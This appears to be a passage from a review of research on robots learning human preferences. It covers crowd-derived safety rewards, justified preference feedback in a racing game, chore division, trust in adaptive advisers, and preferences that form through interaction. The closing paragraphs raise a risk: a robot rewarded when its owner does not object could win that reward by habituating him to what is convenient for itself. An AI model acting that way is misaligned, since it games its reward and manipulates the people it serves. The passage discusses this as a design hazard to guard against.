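A similar split underlies the method that Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use to extract shared safety preferences from comparisons that people made with other goals in mind. One person may want a robot to hurry and another may want it to go slowly, but neither wants it to hit anything. Lin and Brown write the reward of person $z$ as

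$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

where $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 for any other.

If the penalty $K$ is large enough, everyone prefers every safe path to every unsafe one. For example, if personal tastes add or subtract at most 1 point per step, two 20-step paths can differ by at most 40 points in taste, so any $K$ above 40 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward function fitted to unlimited comparisons from these people will also rank safe paths above unsafe ones. But it will reflect their personal tastes too. If most of the data comes from people who like robots to stand still, a robot that adds this reward to a new task will be biased against moving.

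Their method therefore transfers behaviour instead of a reward. One network converts a batch of a person's comparisons into a few numbers that represent that person's tastes. The robot learns a skill, or way of behaving, for each set of numbers. The researchers then freeze the skills and train a second policy to switch between them to maximise reward in a new task. The new task's reward doesn't account for safety, but every skill should already avoid unsafe actions. The restriction to learned behaviours, which was a drawback for Liu and colleagues' agent, therefore serves as the safeguard here.

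Lin and Brown tried this in six simulated environments, where balls had to avoid walls or hazards and walking or swimming bodies had to obey speed limits. The table gives averages, scaled so that a reward of 1 is what an agent earned when it knew the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 is the number of violations by an agent that pursued only the task.

| Agent | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
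| Knows the safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Pursues only the task | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds one reward learned from the whole crowd | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switches between skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

The skills were also less affected when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. Average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02 with the skills, compared with at least 0.1 with the combined reward.

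For both versions, most of the remaining safety cost came from one environment, in which a ball has to reach a target while avoiding six hazards that appear in new places each time. The two versions had safety costs of 0.166 and 0.069 there, compared with 0.101 for the combined reward. It is also the environment most like a room where people move the furniture, so the averages are probably too optimistic for household use.

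The study's comparisons came from a program rather than people, and no physical robot was used. The program's reward functions already contained the shared penalty, so the results show that the method can recover a consensus where one exists, but real crowds may disagree about what is safe. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, the agents became less safe while their task reward hardly changed, so an owner who judged a robot by its finished chores might not notice the problem. The method could also miss a danger that the crowd never had to consider. If everyone in it lived alone, the skills might not include keeping hot pans out of a toddler's reach.

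### Asking for the reason

People can also say why they prefer one clip to another. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, add such reasons to the comparisons in a car-racing game, where the unsafe thing to do is to drive onto the grass. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A network learns to imitate the game from 600 recorded drives.
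2. A person plays ten half-minute rounds in this imitation, and deliberately makes some mistakes.
3. The person watches pairs of clips from those rounds and judges whether each is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better. A reward function learns from these answers.
4. In the original game, the car imagines many possible sequences of actions, begins the one with the highest predicted reward, and soon plans again.

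A person's reason for preferring a clip affects how strongly their answer counts. If they prefer it because the other is unsafe, the training target is a 100% chance of choosing the preferred clip, while for an ordinary preference it is 75%. Under the logistic formula, a 75% chance corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. With a 100% target, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows.

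When the car learned from 500 pairs of clips with reasons, it drove on the grass significantly less than when it learned from preferences alone (p = 0.0036) or from preferences where the person could also call two clips equal (p = 0.0215). Giving reasons took 7.88 seconds per pair, slightly longer than the 7.09 and 7.36 seconds without reasons. However, the car slowed down for bends and covered less of the track, and it scored significantly lower than the version that allowed ties.

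Correct safety judgements matter much more than correct judgements of style. The car still avoided the grass when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. But it coped with errors in at most about 10% of the answers about pairs that showed something unsafe, and its driving broke down at 15%. The main results rest on one person's answers. A second person disagreed on only about 2% of the unsafe pairs that both answered, which suggests that such errors would be rare in this game, though a kitchen has many more borderline cases.

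The recorded drives that Kazantzidis and colleagues call "real-world" data came from the original game, and the researchers leave tests on a physical robot to future work. The reasons came from a fixed list of hazards, and the researchers chose how much weight to give each one. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, slightly reducing the weight on avoiding cars also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

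"It drove onto the grass" also doesn't explain why driving on grass is bad. Somebody may want to protect the lawn or to keep the car from spinning out, but the car learned neither reason. It still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both, probably because it had learned to stay on grey and avoid green. To tell whether avoiding a hazard is an end in itself or a means to something else, a robot would need a reason that does more than name the hazard.

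### Dividing the chores

Some preferences concern the robot itself. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) considers a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot. She doesn't trust it with fragile things, so she prefers to handle the glasses and china herself. The robot is best at lifting plates, which stand upright. A good division gives the robot the plates and cutlery and leaves the rest to her.

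Zhao and colleagues add up three rewards, one for the task, one for what suits the robot and one for what the person likes to do. The robot knows the first two and infers the third from the person's actions. It assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after each action, assuming that she makes Boltzmann-style choices and expects the robot to do its part as well as possible. In another version, the robot also seeks out situations in which her next action would be informative about her preferences.

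Five people tried both versions in an online game about clearing away objects, with no physical robot. By the last round, teams with the information-seeking robot earned 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 72% for the simpler version and 62% and 48% for two other methods. The researchers did no statistical tests because there were so few participants. In a larger set of simulations, seeking information reduced the team's reward in the early rounds and brought no significant gain.

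The dishwasher example also shows how a robot can mistake a means for an end. The person unloads the glasses because she doesn't want them broken, but the model can record only that she likes unloading glasses. If the robot later got a gentler hand, she might happily let it unload everything, but with this model it would keep leaving the glasses to her. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula covers only what a person wants to do herself, not what she wants the robot to do. The two can be quite different. For example, many of Basu and colleagues' students wanted a car to drive more cautiously than they drove themselves.

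### Why the door is open

A man who works at home always leaves his study door open. He may want air, or he may want to hear his small daughter, who naps across the hall. His robot's task is to save on heating. The study has no radiator, so the open door lets warmth out of the hall, and the robot could shut the door and open the study window instead. That would suit him if he only wants air, but he would no longer hear his daughter.

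Watching more afternoons like these won't help the robot, because the door is open in either case. It has to wait for circumstances to change or change them itself. The table is based on the assumption that the man would rather shut the door when he doesn't need it open, perhaps because the hall is noisy. Without a reason like that, he might leave it open whatever happened.

| Circumstance | Wants air | Wants to hear his daughter | Wants both | Habit, or likes an open door |
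|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open, daughter at home | Shuts it | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Window shut, daughter away | Leaves it open | Shuts it | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Window open, daughter away | Shuts it | Shuts it | Shuts it | Leaves it open |

Asking a question is quicker, but the question has to distinguish between the possible reasons for wanting the door open. All four men would say yes to "Do you want the door open?", while only the man who wants air would say yes to "If I opened the window, could I shut the door?" The robot could also ask directly what the door is open for.

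The two mistakes have very different consequences. If the robot wrongly infers that he is listening for his daughter, it might shut the door and switch on a baby monitor. The study gets stuffy, and he notices and opens the door again. If it wrongly infers that he wants air, he may not notice the mistake, because the only sign would be a cry he can't hear. The robot would then become more confident in its wrong inference because he hadn't complained.

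Suppose a robot gains 5 points by shutting the door and opening the window if he wants only air, but loses 200 if he is listening for his daughter. Interrupting him with a question loses it 1 point. A robot that is 95% sure he wants air would lose 5.25 points on average by going ahead. If it asks first and leaves the door alone when he is listening, it gains 3.75 on average. Going ahead without asking is better only if the robot is more than 99.5% sure.

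A robot could also infer that he values an open study door for its own sake. It would then hold the door open on days when his daughter was with her grandparents, letting the heat out. When he took his work to the kitchen, it would have no reason to leave the kitchen door open or put off the vacuuming so that he could hear her. In the worst case, it could stand propping the study door open while the child cried, like the agent in the three-state example that stayed forever at a step on the way to its goal.

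### Trust in a robot that adapts

Much of the work on learning people's preferences assumes that a robot that shares those preferences is a better partner. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, with 24 students playing a computer-game mission. A soldier had to search 40 sites, some containing a threat. Sending an armoured robot in first protected the soldier but took about 15 seconds. An automated adviser recommended whether to send the robot, and the student decided.

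Each student completed three missions, each with a different adviser. One adviser kept its own fixed weights for health and time and assumed the student shared them. Another inferred the student's weights from her choices using a form of IRL, but used them only to predict what she would do. The adaptive adviser inferred her weights and adopted them as its own.

| Average result | Fixed weights | Learns but doesn't adopt | Adaptive |
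|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The adaptive adviser clearly did better on every measure except performance, where the differences weren't statistically significant. The students trusted it more and felt that they were performing better. Bhat and colleagues found that the students acted much the same whichever adviser they had, probably because they could see the threat level for themselves. The adaptive adviser mostly recommended what they would have done anyway. So people's trust in a robot is weak evidence that its advice is good, since they might trust a robot just as much if it merely echoed their judgement.

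In a simulation the researchers ran before the experiment, mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. If this holds for people, a robot that puts mugs in the wrong cupboard should lose less trust than one that misjudges the study door. But the experiment used only one level of risk, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, so it didn't test that prediction. The simulation also showed that shared values don't guarantee trust. When person and robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low, because the simulated people judged each recommendation by what happened next, and a precaution looked like a waste of time when no threat turned up.

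### Preferences that form along the way

All these methods assume that a person's preferences exist before the robot arrives. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with the machines learning those preferences. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand. If a robot shuts the study door every afternoon, the man may get used to the quiet and start to prefer it. His past behaviour would then be a poor guide to what he wants now, and the robot would have partly caused his new preference.

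A robot can guard against acting on an outdated guess by staying uncertain and asking. Zhao and colleagues' robot already keeps several possibilities open, and Shah and Krasheninnikov want theirs to ask when the room and the command conflict. But Kanwal and Tran point out that asking also influences people. In well-known experiments, people judged a medical treatment differently when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers were equivalent. Similarly, "Shall I keep the noise out?" and "Shall I shut the door, so that you can't hear your daughter?" propose the same action but would probably get different answers.

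Their own review of the psychology suggests a partial answer. When circumstances change, people often keep the same goal but change how they pursue it. The man's wish to hear his daughter is therefore likely to be more stable than his preference about the door, and a robot's question is less likely to have created it. This is another reason to ask why the door is open, and not just whether it should stay open.

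The objection is harder to answer when no settled goal lies behind a preference, such as how tidy a room should be or how much of the cooking to hand over, because the person may have no existing answer for the robot to discover. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how a system changes people's preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and the system doesn't manipulate them. This is hard to do, because finding out what someone endorses requires more questions, which can influence the answer again.

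Designers would also have to be careful about rewarding the robot whenever its owner doesn't object, because it could do well either by learning what he wants or by getting him used to what is easy for the robot. A record of his objections would look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, designers could have him live without the robot's help for a week and see whether he goes back to his old habits, although that would not settle which of his preferences the robot should serve.
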